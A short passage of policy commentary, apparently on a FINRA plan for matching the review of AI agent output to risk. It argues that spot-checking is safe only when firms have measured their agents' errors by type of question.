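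Matching review to risk is sensible, but it depends on firms knowing where their agents go wrong. A firm that has measured its agent's errors by type of question could safely only spot-check some routine material. The firms with no safeguards would be guessing, and FINRA's plan would give them more freedom to guess unless it also required them to show how they judged the risk.
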